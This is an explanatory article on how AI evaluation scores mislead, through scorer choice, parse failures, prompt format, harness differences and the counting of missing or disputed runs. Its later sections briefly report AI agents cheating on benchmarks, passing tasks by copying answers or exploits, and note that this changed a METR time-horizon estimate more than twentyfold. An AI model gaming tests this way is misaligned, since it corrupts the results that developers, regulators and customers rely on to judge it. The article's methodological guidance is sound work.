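# Misleading summary scores in AI evaluation reports: how they arise and how to check them

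## How test results become a headline number

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of questions, requests or tasks and scores the answers. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release. Regulators, customers and outside researchers use them to judge what a model can do and what harm it might cause. A large evaluation yields thousands of results, but the report usually gives only a few percentages. Those percentages can be accurate and still leave out the failures that matter most to the reader. The omission may be deliberate, or nobody may have noticed it.

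### From test case to published claim

Suppose a company wants to know how often its language model, model A, refuses to help with harmful requests. (This example is invented.) The staff write 1,000 harmful requests, each of which is a *test case*. They send each one to the model once, and each attempt is a *run*. The software that sends the requests, with its prompts, tools and limits on time and length, is the *harness*. A *scorer* turns each of the model's replies into a score, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The scorer can be a rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", a person with written instructions, or a second language model that grades the reply, known as an LLM judge.

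Careful staff save the request, reply, score and settings of every run in a *case-level record*. They then count Model A's refusals and divide the total, 951, by the *denominator*, 1,000, to get a *summary score* of 95.1%. The company has probably computed other summary scores, for earlier versions of the model or for other prompts. Someone picks the one that will lead the report, the *headline number*, and someone writes the sentence around it: "Model A is 95.1% safe."

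Each step loses information. Scoring reduces a page of text to a 1 or a 0, and counting reduces a thousand of these scores to one total. A total of 49 failures in 1,000 requests could come from more than 10<sup>83</sup> different sets of requests. The 49 might be rude jokes, or they might include every request in the test about nerve agents. The final step changes the word "refused" to "safe" and leaves the number the same.

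Before anyone could write 951 over 1,000, the staff also had to settle several things that the percentage conceals:

- which instructions the model received along with each request
- what the scorer counts as a refusal, for instance when the model declines and then helps anyway
- which requests or runs to exclude before dividing
- whether every request counts equally
- how many attempts to make at each request
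- which version of model A to test, and with which safeguards switched on

Decisions of this kind can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, because the evaluations used different harnesses.

The remedy is simple in principle: write down the decisions behind the score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, calls summary statistics useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own. It asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and of any LLM judge, together with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also asks them to tag each log with its purpose (debugging, development or final test), because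 without the tag nobody can later tell a final result from a trial that happened to look good. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the rules that turned text into a score, because a changed parser can give the same outputs a different result. Published results often include much less detail. Across 31 reporting formats, Batzner and colleagues found the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, only 23% of the time on average.

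### The confidence interval and what it leaves out

The 1,000 requests are a sample. If the staff had written a different 1,000 of the same kind, model A might have refused 940 of them, or 960. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this sampling adds to the measured refusal rate. If many evaluators each drew a fresh sample and calculated a 95% interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true refusal rate.

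For a proportion, a good recipe is the Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends over the textbook approximation for small samples. With $\hat p$ for the observed proportion, $n$ for the number of test cases and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

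For model A, $\hat p = 0.951$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The centre is 94.9% and the half-width is about 1.35 percentage points, so the interval runs from 93.6% to 96.3%. Although this interval is narrow, the corresponding failure rate on such requests runs from 3.7% to 6.4%, and the upper figure is about 1.7 times the lower.

The textbook formula would give nearly the same interval here, but it is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%, where safety results tend to fall. *LatentMD* (2026) gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts. The textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that failure is impossible, while Wilson's runs from 97.9% to 100%. Chance also affects small tests more than readers tend to expect. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, a score of 83 out of 100 has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that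 scores 87 may be no better.

Reports often omit measures of uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

But an interval covers only sampling noise, not scorer errors. If 30 of the 951 model A responses scored as refusals open with an apology and then supply the recipe, the correct count is 921, and the correct score of 92.1% lies below the whole interval.

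*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge can matter. Three LLM judges graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Messing split the uncertainty in the average score by its source. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, more than any other source, and disagreement between judges over particular cases accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and a second one on political ideology, standard errors computed in the ordinary way were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the same held for model A, which is not guaranteed, its margin of 1.35 points would grow to between 3 and 4.5. Three judges are a small panel, and Messing's correction is deliberately wide for a reader who cares only about those three. Still, testing model A on ten thousand requests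 would shrink its margin to about 0.4 points without reducing the judge's error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same result for benchmark design, where disagreement between judges adds a term to the error that extra test cases do not reduce.

Confidence intervals also don't account for selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated picking the top scorer from 50 equally good candidates. For one of the methods it compared, the winner's 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every miss was too high. The intervals were centered too high rather than too narrow, because the top scorer among equally good candidates is mostly the one that got lucky.

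### Manipulation, selective reporting and honest error

Suppose that 95.1% overstates model A's performance. If the staff tried four scorers, noticed that one counts evasive but helpful replies as refusals, and kept it because it gave the best figure, they manipulated the result. *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?* (2017) uses a definition of research falsification that includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research is misrepresented, and it treats such an omission as fraud only if it is intentional. An unintentional omission is bad practice and perhaps unethical.

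Or they might have tested the model under five sets of instructions, decided that four of the set-ups were faulty, and reported the fifth without mentioning the rest. Although they believe what they publish, this is selective reporting, because they chose the result after seeing all five and did not say so. Ordinary research pressures encourage this. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) points out that researchers who have to show an improvement have a motive to pick the datasets that suit their method.

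A bug in the scorer can also make a score misleading. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests for AI research agents, describes a model that refused correctly but received no credit because its wording did not match the grader's pattern. The mistake was not visible in the aggregate score, and the researchers found it by reading the transcript. A pattern that matches too much would raise the score instead.

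Deliberate distortion can also go in either direction. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers review about 100 studies, describes developers understating a model's capability, for instance to avoid attention from regulators. The direction of an error is therefore weak evidence about motive.

All of these histories produce the same percentage because the score depends only on the counts, which are the same whatever the staff knew or wanted. Separating the cases takes more than one kind of document. With case-level records, an outsider can rescore the replies and find the bug, but cannot find the four abandoned set-ups unless the log covers every run. A dated plan written before the results came in shows whether the staff had already chosen the set-up. Intent is harder still to establish because it depends on what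 particular people knew at the time.

Missing documentation is poor evidence that a company meant to mislead, because evaluation reports so often lack it. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that catalogues how evaluators test models, treats an absent field as a claim not made rather than an error, which seems the right default. A customer deciding whether to deploy model A can mostly ignore motive, because 30 uncounted failures do the same damage whether they were left out deliberately or by accident. Motive does matter when the customer decides whether to believe the company's next report.

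### The argument against relying on averages

Even an honest, correctly scored average can mislead. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, that aggregation hides where a system fails, which is often what people need to know when deciding whether to use it. Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

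The average also depends on who is in the test. If darker-skinned women make up a fifth of the test images, and the program errs on about 3.9% of the rest, overall accuracy is 90%. If their share falls to a twentieth, accuracy rises to about 94.6%, though the program has not changed.

Burnell and colleagues also complain that researchers seldom explain or even consider the decision to weight tasks equally, which assumes that the tasks matter equally. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, averaged scores across the tasks, so one about understanding sports counted as much as one about causal reasoning. For model A, equal weights make a request for an insult count as much as a request for a weapon.

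They recommend that reports break down results by features that researchers expect, or have shown, to affect performance, and explain how the results were aggregated. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label each test case with them. Evaluators should publish the result for every case and its labels, so that others can run analyses the original team did not think of. Such analyses can turn up findings like one of their examples, in which an AI system beat six radiologists overall at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had caught.

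The article acknowledges that labelling takes work and that small subsets of the data can show patterns that are due to chance, so researchers should name the important features in advance where they can. It also recognises that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent release. Storage seems a smaller obstacle now than it may have been in 2023. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which takes the proposal further, comes with a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It argues that every benchmark run already produces item-level data and that evaluators routinely discard it once they have the aggregate score.

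Results from harmful-request tests are harder to publish in full. Publishing the 49 requests that got through would show attackers what works, and publishing the other 951 would let future models train on the test. ISED suggests giving the sensitive detail to developers and trusted government bodies, and a general description to everyone else. This is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves the public relying on someone else's reading of the records.

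### The case for a summary

Summary scores are still necessary. Burnell and colleagues call their use understandable, since they show performance at a glance and allow simple comparisons. The stronger argument is that somebody has to decide whether to release model A, so a thousand results must eventually be reduced to a yes or no. If the report does not combine them by a stated rule, readers will weigh them in some unstated way, probably relying on the three or four transcripts they remember best.

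Averaging also reduces noise, which a list of cases cannot do. One refusal is weak evidence about model A, because the same request might succeed on the next attempt. With a thousand runs, the margin of error on the refusal rate is about 1.4 points. If the runs are independent, the margin shrinks with the square root of their number, so four times as many runs halve it. Breaking the results down by topic loses some of that precision. If the company split its test into 50 topics of 20 requests each, and model A refused 18 of the 20 on one topic, the Wilson interval for that topic would run from 70% to 97%. With 50 such topics, a few would look alarming by chance.

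Which summary to use depends on the decision. NAAIMES recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A company that wants to know how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal can use the mean. A company worried about a single successful request for a nerve agent needs a worst-case statistic, which 95.1% does not approximate.

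## Setting the prompt, the harness and the answer format

Before the company sends model A its 1,000 requests, someone has to write the instructions that go with them, choose the software that delivers them and decide what form the replies must take. In tests from 2025 and 2026, changing these choices while keeping the same questions sometimes made no difference and sometimes moved a model's score by tens of points.

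### How a scorer finds the answer

A test with fixed correct answers usually asks for the answer in a fixed place, so that a program can find it. Take a science question with four options, where the correct one is C:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason and then finish with a line such as "Answer: C".
2. The model writes until it finishes or reaches the limit on output length.
3. The harness strips out anything that isn't part of the reply, such as a separate reasoning trace or the asterisks that make text bold.
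4. A search pattern looks for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter from A to D.
5. The program compares the letter it finds with the answer key.
6. If the pattern finds nothing, the program records a default score, usually zero.

A reply that ends "so the third option is right" fails at step 4 and gets the same zero as a reply that wrongly picks B. So does a correct argument that hits the length limit just before stating its answer. Both are *parse failures*, meaning the scorer could not extract an answer, whether or not the model had reached one.

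Parse failures lower the score on a capability test, but they can raise it on a safety test. For example, if an LLM judge flags harmful replies and the program counts every unflagged reply as safe, a harmful reply counts as safe whenever the program can't parse the judge's verdict.

*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) studied whether small language models reason better after training on worked procedures. The test had 200 tasks. A program graded 167 of them by looking for a line beginning "ANSWER:", and an LLM judge graded the other 33. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0 out of 200 before training. Spot checks found replies that reasoned step by step to the right answer but left out the "ANSWER:" line. Strozzi ran the model again, sent every reply to the judge, and got pass rates of 85% without a written procedure in the prompt and 84% with one.

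The missing line can't fully explain the score of zero, though. The pattern decided only 167 tasks, and a model this competent should have passed some of the 33 that originally went to the judge. The second figure also comes from new replies, so something else may have differed between the two set-ups.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, are cleaner because Strozzi rescored the same replies. With the procedure in the prompt, Haiku's pass rate rose from 80.0% under the original scoring to 98.5% under the judge. A 2-billion-parameter model that had learned the answer format in training rose from 82.5% to 91.5%. The small model's lead of 2.5 points therefore became a deficit of 7 points. Strozzi had first interpreted the result as the small model overtaking Haiku, but withdrew that interpretation. The judge might have favored Haiku because both came from the same developer,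 but a judge from a different developer gave almost the same scores (97.5% for Haiku and 91.5% for the small model).

Stronger models have the same trouble. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested language models on unpublished problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The problems required lists of answers, and most models struggled to format them correctly. After seeing the outputs, the organisers wrote custom parsing rules to repair them. With custom parsing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1 and the open model GLM 5.2 scored 45.0. In a separate experiment without it, Opus averaged 60.1 over three runs.

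That 15-point gap reflects both the parser's effect and ordinary variation between runs. GPT 5.6 Sol scored slightly higher in the experiment without custom parsing (55.8) than in the one with it (52.2), which a more forgiving parser can't explain. Repair rules written after the fact are also risky because they tend to fix whatever their author happened to notice. In this case, the olympiad's jury provided an outside check by grading five of the systems by hand, and it ranked them in the same order as the automatic scores.

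The most extreme case is in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which gave Phi-4-Reasoning 238 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Depending on the prompt, the extractor found no answer in 95.8% to 98.3% of the replies (228 to 234 of them), leaving few answers to score. The harness cut replies off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and nearly all the replies contained a reasoning trace, so many probably ran out of room before reaching an answer.

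A simple bound shows how little such a score can support. If the scorer marks $c$ of $n$ replies correct and cannot read $u$ of them, the accuracy it would have found by reading everything lies in

$$\frac{c}{n} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{c+u}{n}$$

With 234 of 238 replies unread, the possible score ranges from under 2% to over 98%. Manik and Wang therefore don't treat the score as a measure of the model's mathematical ability. They do count it against the model as a product, since a customer using the same interface would get no usable answers either. That seems fair, as long as the report makes clear whether its claim is about the model's mathematical ability or about the product.

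### When the format makes the reasoning worse

A format requirement can also make a model's answers worse. Software often needs replies in JSON, a notation of labelled fields that other programs can read, and a model that has to fill in those fields while working on a problem may get the problem wrong. Readers can't distinguish these errors from parse failures using a strict score alone.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) set out to measure the loss by itself. They define the tax as accuracy with free-form replies minus accuracy with a required format, and they tested four formats (JSON, XML, LaTeX and Markdown) on ten models. When a structured reply would not parse, they searched it more loosely for the answer, to keep parse failures out of the figure. On competition maths, this scorer still missed correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup, which inflated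 the tax, so they switched to an LLM judge.

Under this lenient scoring, the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) still lost accuracy. In 144 comparisons across models, tasks, formats and two ways of generating the reply, Lee and colleagues found 72 statistically significant losses and 4 significant gains. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant results. Asking for the format accounted for most of the loss, lowering accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Blocking every token that would break the format lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Three newer commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for the format.

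Fan (2026) reports a very different result for Haiku in *Capacity, Not Format*. On 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, requiring JSON lowered Haiku's score from 88.7% to 52.5% and the older GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score hardly changed (89.3% to 88.7%). Every completed reply parsed, so extraction failures don't explain the drops.

Fan's JSON instructions were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the plain prompt, and required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. As a control, Fan wrote a prose prompt that required the same content in no particular format. Haiku scored 80.7% with this prompt, so the longer instructions account for 8 of the 36 points that Haiku lost, and the JSON format accounts for the other 28.

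Much of Haiku's loss came from truncation, because its JSON replies hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss had another cause, since it persisted with four times the token budget and no truncated replies. Fan proposes that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is already near its limits. This would reconcile the two papers, because Lee and colleagues tested Haiku on a broader set of maths problems, where it was further from its limits. But the schemas and length limits also differed between the papers, and Fan's evidence that formatting lowers even the strongest models' accuracy is thin. It rests on Opus 4.7 falling from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of 7 answers in 133.

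"Structured output" isn't even one condition. Fan ran GPT-4o-mini on the hard problems in four ways:

- free-form reasoning: 60%
- the provider's own JSON switch, with no schema: 51%, a drop that was not statistically significant
- the long JSON instructions: 34%
- a forced function call, where the model has to submit its answer to a program and in practice writes no reasoning first: 10%

A report that lists "GPT-4o-mini, MATH Level 5, structured output" could mean any of the last three.

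Both papers found that most of the loss goes away if the model reasons first and formats afterwards. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 82.0% with delayed formatting and 54.3% with simultaneous formatting. An evaluator who wants to measure reasoning and also needs tidy output can usually have both if they allow some extra tokens.

### Prompt wording and the order of options

Manik and Wang cite early work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that open models were highly sensitive to changes in prompt formatting that didn't alter the prompt's meaning. Sclar and colleagues argued that a report based on one prompt format could misrepresent a model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, relabelling the options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models.

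That last example comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), who think the scoring causes much of this sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual rigid scoring with an LLM judge that checked whether a reply matched the correct answer in meaning. For the open model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, rigid scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

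A carefully written scoring program can be as stable as a judge. On MATH, where the rule-based scorer recognised equivalent algebraic expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

This is good evidence that earlier work overstated how much average scores depend on wording, but it doesn't show that the earlier researchers simply failed to recognise correct replies. In the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method was *log-likelihood scoring*, in which the model writes no reply. The harness computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable as the model's answer. Replacing this with a judge changes the model's task as well as how its answer is scored.

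Average scores can also stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. For the rest, correctness depended on the wording, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average. This is acceptable for deciding which of two models is better, but it is a bigger problem in a test of harmful requests, because an attacker can try all 12 wordings and needs only one to work.

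Some apparent sensitivity to set-up is sampling noise. In its newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compares four widely used code libraries for GPQA Diamond, which use different prompts and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got scores from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, because the test has only 198 questions and a single score in that range has a margin of about 6 points either way. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on the news site The Decoder, cited the range as evidence that set-up matters but left out this caveat.

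The order of the options can make a score misleading, and better answer matching would not catch the problem. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was option A for all 500 questions in their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A program that always printed "A" would have scored 100% on that copy, but 23.8% after they shuffled the options. Without the shuffling, any tendency to favour the first option would have counted as truthfulness, and an LLM judge would have given the same scores.

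### The harness around the model

When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the harness determines which tools the model has, what it sees after each step and what it remembers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI, which calls the harness a scaffold.

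The company that hosts the model matters too. Several firms may serve the same open model, in principle with the same results. The authors of the Epoch AI post ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each. In The Decoder's account of the results, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two providers and below 40% through two others. The causes were mundane:

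- some providers turned requests away because of rate limits
- some returned empty or truncated replies
- some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised
- for gpt-oss, one never received the setting for reasoning effort, so its "low", "medium" and "high" scores came out the same

Requests that still failed after three retries counted as wrong answers, a practice Epoch AI avoids in its regular benchmark results. The low scores therefore reflect the service's reliability at least as much as the model's ability, but a reader who saw only "GLM-4.6: 40%" couldn't tell.

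The largest gap of this kind in 2026 involved GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two headline scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

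| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also use different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use "max" and 45 when both use "high". Astra scores 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at "max", so on these games keeping earlier work helped more than thinking harder at each step.

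In ARC Prize's view, one harness shows how models compare through an identical, minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. A buyer choosing between developers would want the first score, and a customer who will use OpenAI's own interface would want the second. The 62.7% figure is misleading for someone who needs to know the most that Astra can do.

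Reports of these scores soon dropped the harness labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives 99.9% in its opening passage and names no harness. News coverage then compared that figure with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the mix-up and admits that the site's own launch story had made it. The 7.8% also understated what Sol could do. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the gain from two settings that retain reasoning and condense long conversations. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

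### Partial and full credit

Even when the prompt, harness and outputs are fixed, different scoring rules can produce very different scores. Suppose an office agent attempts 100 tasks of ten steps each, and in every task it completes nine steps but fails to save the file at the end. It scores 90% if each step earns partial credit, but 0% if only finished tasks count. Both scores are correct, but neither is comparable to another agent's score under the other rule.

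The linguistics olympiad test used both kinds of rule on the same answers. Exact match gives credit only for a fully correct answer. The other rule, chrF, gives partial credit for short runs of characters that the answer shares with the correct one. Sánchez and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Claude Opus 4.8, chrF was 82.9 and exact match 68.1, which gives the 75.1 reported above. The choice of rule matters more for weak systems. On tasks where the top ten contest entries all scored zero on exact match, chrF was often between 23 and 53.

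The human jury scored those entries much lower than the automatic scoring did. It gave the winning entry 5.9 points, compared with an automatic score of 19.8. Opus scored slightly higher with the jury (79.5) than with the automatic scoring (75.1). The jury also graded the written explanations, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. Still, an answer can share many letters with the right one without showing any grasp of the language.

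Partial credit is useful when a task is so hard that every model scores zero on completion, because it can show which models are getting closer. In a safety test, the right scoring rule depends on whether the model acts alone or with a person's help. A model that completes nine of the ten steps toward a working cyberattack has failed if it acts alone, but may have succeeded if a competent person is there to do the tenth.

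### Fixing the settings and reporting them

To compare models, an evaluator should hold everything else fixed: the prompt, temperature, length limit, tools, harness and scoring rule, and, for open models, the provider where possible. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, the Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same command-line harness instead of its developer's own. The report should also state the settings. Epoch AI states its choice of temperature and system prompt and publishes the code that defines several of its tests.

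Using identical settings for every model can be unfair. A 512-token limit applied to all models made Phi-4-Reasoning's score almost meaningless. A second set of results, with each model in the set-up its developer recommends, guards against this if the report labels it as clearly as ARC Prize does. But Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. Tuning on separate practice questions would reduce that risk.

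Next, the evaluator should score every saved output twice, with a strict scorer that accepts only the required format and a lenient one that accepts the answer wherever it appears. The gap between the two scores is how much of the result depends on format. In Strozzi's test, the gap was 18.5 points for Haiku and smaller for the small models, so a reader could have seen from the two sets of scores that the ranking was fragile.

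Lenient scorers can also be wrong. Fan's scorer falls back on the last number in the reply, which could come from a line of checking rather than the answer, so someone should read a sample of the replies on which the two scorers disagree. Which score should lead the report depends on the intended use. If a customer's software will crash on malformed JSON, the strict score is the realistic one.

Reports should give each model's parse-failure rate next to its score and count truncated replies separately. For example, "71% strict, 78% lenient, 9% unparsed, of which 6% hit the length limit" fits on one line of a table and lets the reader work out the bounds given earlier. Unparsed replies should stay in the denominator, because dropping them raises the score and hides the formatting problem.

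Finally, when the format changes between one report and the next, the evaluator should run the old model again in the new format. Write $A$ for the old model's score and $B$ for the new model's. The apparent improvement then splits into two parts:

$$B_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} \;=\; (B_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}) \;+\; (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}})$$

Re-running the old model in the new format separates the difference between the models from the effect of the format. Without the re-run, a reader sees only the total. Running the new model in the old format also works, and that result exists for Astra. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 54.9 points. Changing Astra's harness and effort setting added another 37.2 points, bringing its score to 99.9%. So about two-fifths of the widely repeated 92.1-point jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from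 a change in the test, although a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous. The split might be different if Sol were run in the new harness, since a harness can help one model more than another.

If the old model is no longer available to run, the evaluator can mark the break and leave the two scores unconnected. For example, Epoch AI notes at the top of its *SWE-bench Verified* page that the harness had a significant upgrade in February 2026, so readers know not to attribute a rise across that date to the models alone.

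## Deciding which tasks and runs count

After settling the prompt, the harness and the scoring rule, an evaluator still has to choose the score's denominator and decide how to count planned tasks that never start, runs that crash or hit the time limit, and passes that turn out to be copied answers.

### Counting from plan to score

Five counts, each no larger than the one before, show where tasks drop out.

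| Count | What it includes | Typical reason for a loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | every task in the chosen test set | (starting point) |
| Attempted | tasks the harness gave to the model | the test environment would not start |
| Completed | runs that reached an end | crash, service error, timeout |
| Valid | runs that tested the intended skill | broken task, cheating |
| Scored | runs that the scorer marked pass or fail | parse failure |

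Suppose a coding test has 500 tasks, but the environment fails to start on 23 of them. The evaluator runs the other 477, and the model passes 330, or 69.2% of the tasks run. Its score on all 500 tasks would have been between 66.0%, if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and 70.6%, if it had passed them all. These limits come from the same formula as the bounds for unread replies, applied to missing tasks instead.

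Leaving the 23 out amounts to assuming that the model would have passed 69.2% of them. This is reasonable if they failed to start for a reason unrelated to difficulty, but 69.2% is too high if they involve, say, the largest codebases, which need the most memory and are also the hardest to work on.

The numbers 500 and 477 come from OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 that it had validated on its own infrastructure. The best result was 71%, from a version of o3 trained to be helpful without refusing. Its score on all 500 tasks would be roughly 68% to 72%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. OpenAI printed the 477 beside the benchmark's name and used the same subset for every model, so the missing tasks don't distort comparisons within the card. Comparisons between developers are less reliable, since Anthropic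 used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Epoch AI handles the same problem well. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and it gives typical reasons, such as tests that need network access. It also calculates that the omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model failed all 16 and passed everything else. The likely effect is far smaller, because at least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, and dropping all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%.

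Evaluators can exclude runs as well as tasks. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI gave the model five tries at each task and averaged only the tries that produced a non-empty patch (a proposed change to the code). If four tries came back empty and the fifth passed, the model scored 100% on that task instead of 20%. If all five were empty, it scored zero.

### Timeouts, crashes and other disputed runs

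Counting disputed runs as failures gives the lowest score, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives a score in between. The right choice depends on what went wrong in those runs.

| Outcome | Counted as failure | Counted as success | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | measures ability within the time limit | fair only if the unfinished work passes | favours models that run out of time on hard tasks |
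| Crash or service error | lowers the score for faults outside the model | hard to justify | fair if crashes are unrelated to difficulty |
| Refusal | understates ability without safeguards | right for a test of harmful requests | hides how often users get no help |
| Parse failure | mixes format errors with wrong answers | credits unread answers | hides the formatting problem |
| Broken task | penalises correct work | credits unchecked work | can repair the score, or bias it |
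| Cheating | misses tasks the model could have solved honestly | credits the exploit as the skill | loses data where cheating is common |

How an evaluation counts timeouts can change a score by ten points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave each coding agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit on 78 of 642 tasks but passed 65 of them, for an overall score of 94.9%. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered the score to about 84.7%, and excluding timeouts would have raised it to about 96.5%.

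Re-runs need a rule too. In a separate comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues ran a task once more if the first attempt hit the limit or the infrastructure killed it, unless that attempt had already passed. This rule can only raise a score, because passing attempts are never re-run. But the team wrote it down and applied it identically to all nine combinations of model and harness, so the comparison stays reasonably fair. In 13 runs, the grader crashed because the harness had given the agent a different version of a program, and the team counted these runs as failures. Seven of them involved the model Kimi K3, five in one harness and two in another. If all seven had passed, the gap between those harnesses would have narrowed from 1.7 points to about 1.2.

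Better settings can prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, differed by 6 points between the most and least generous computing resources. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated time, processors and memory for version 4.0 by running tasks with generous limits and then choosing limits that leave the results unchanged. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the length limit. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a harness with a hard limit of a million tokens. It requires the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000, and gives a score of zero if the model still submits nothing.

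### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, the treatment of cheating changed one estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, was measuring the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may finish much faster or slower. METR fits a curve to the results on software tasks of different lengths. With $t$ for the human time a task takes and $h$ for the time horizon, the curve has the form

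$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the probability is one half.

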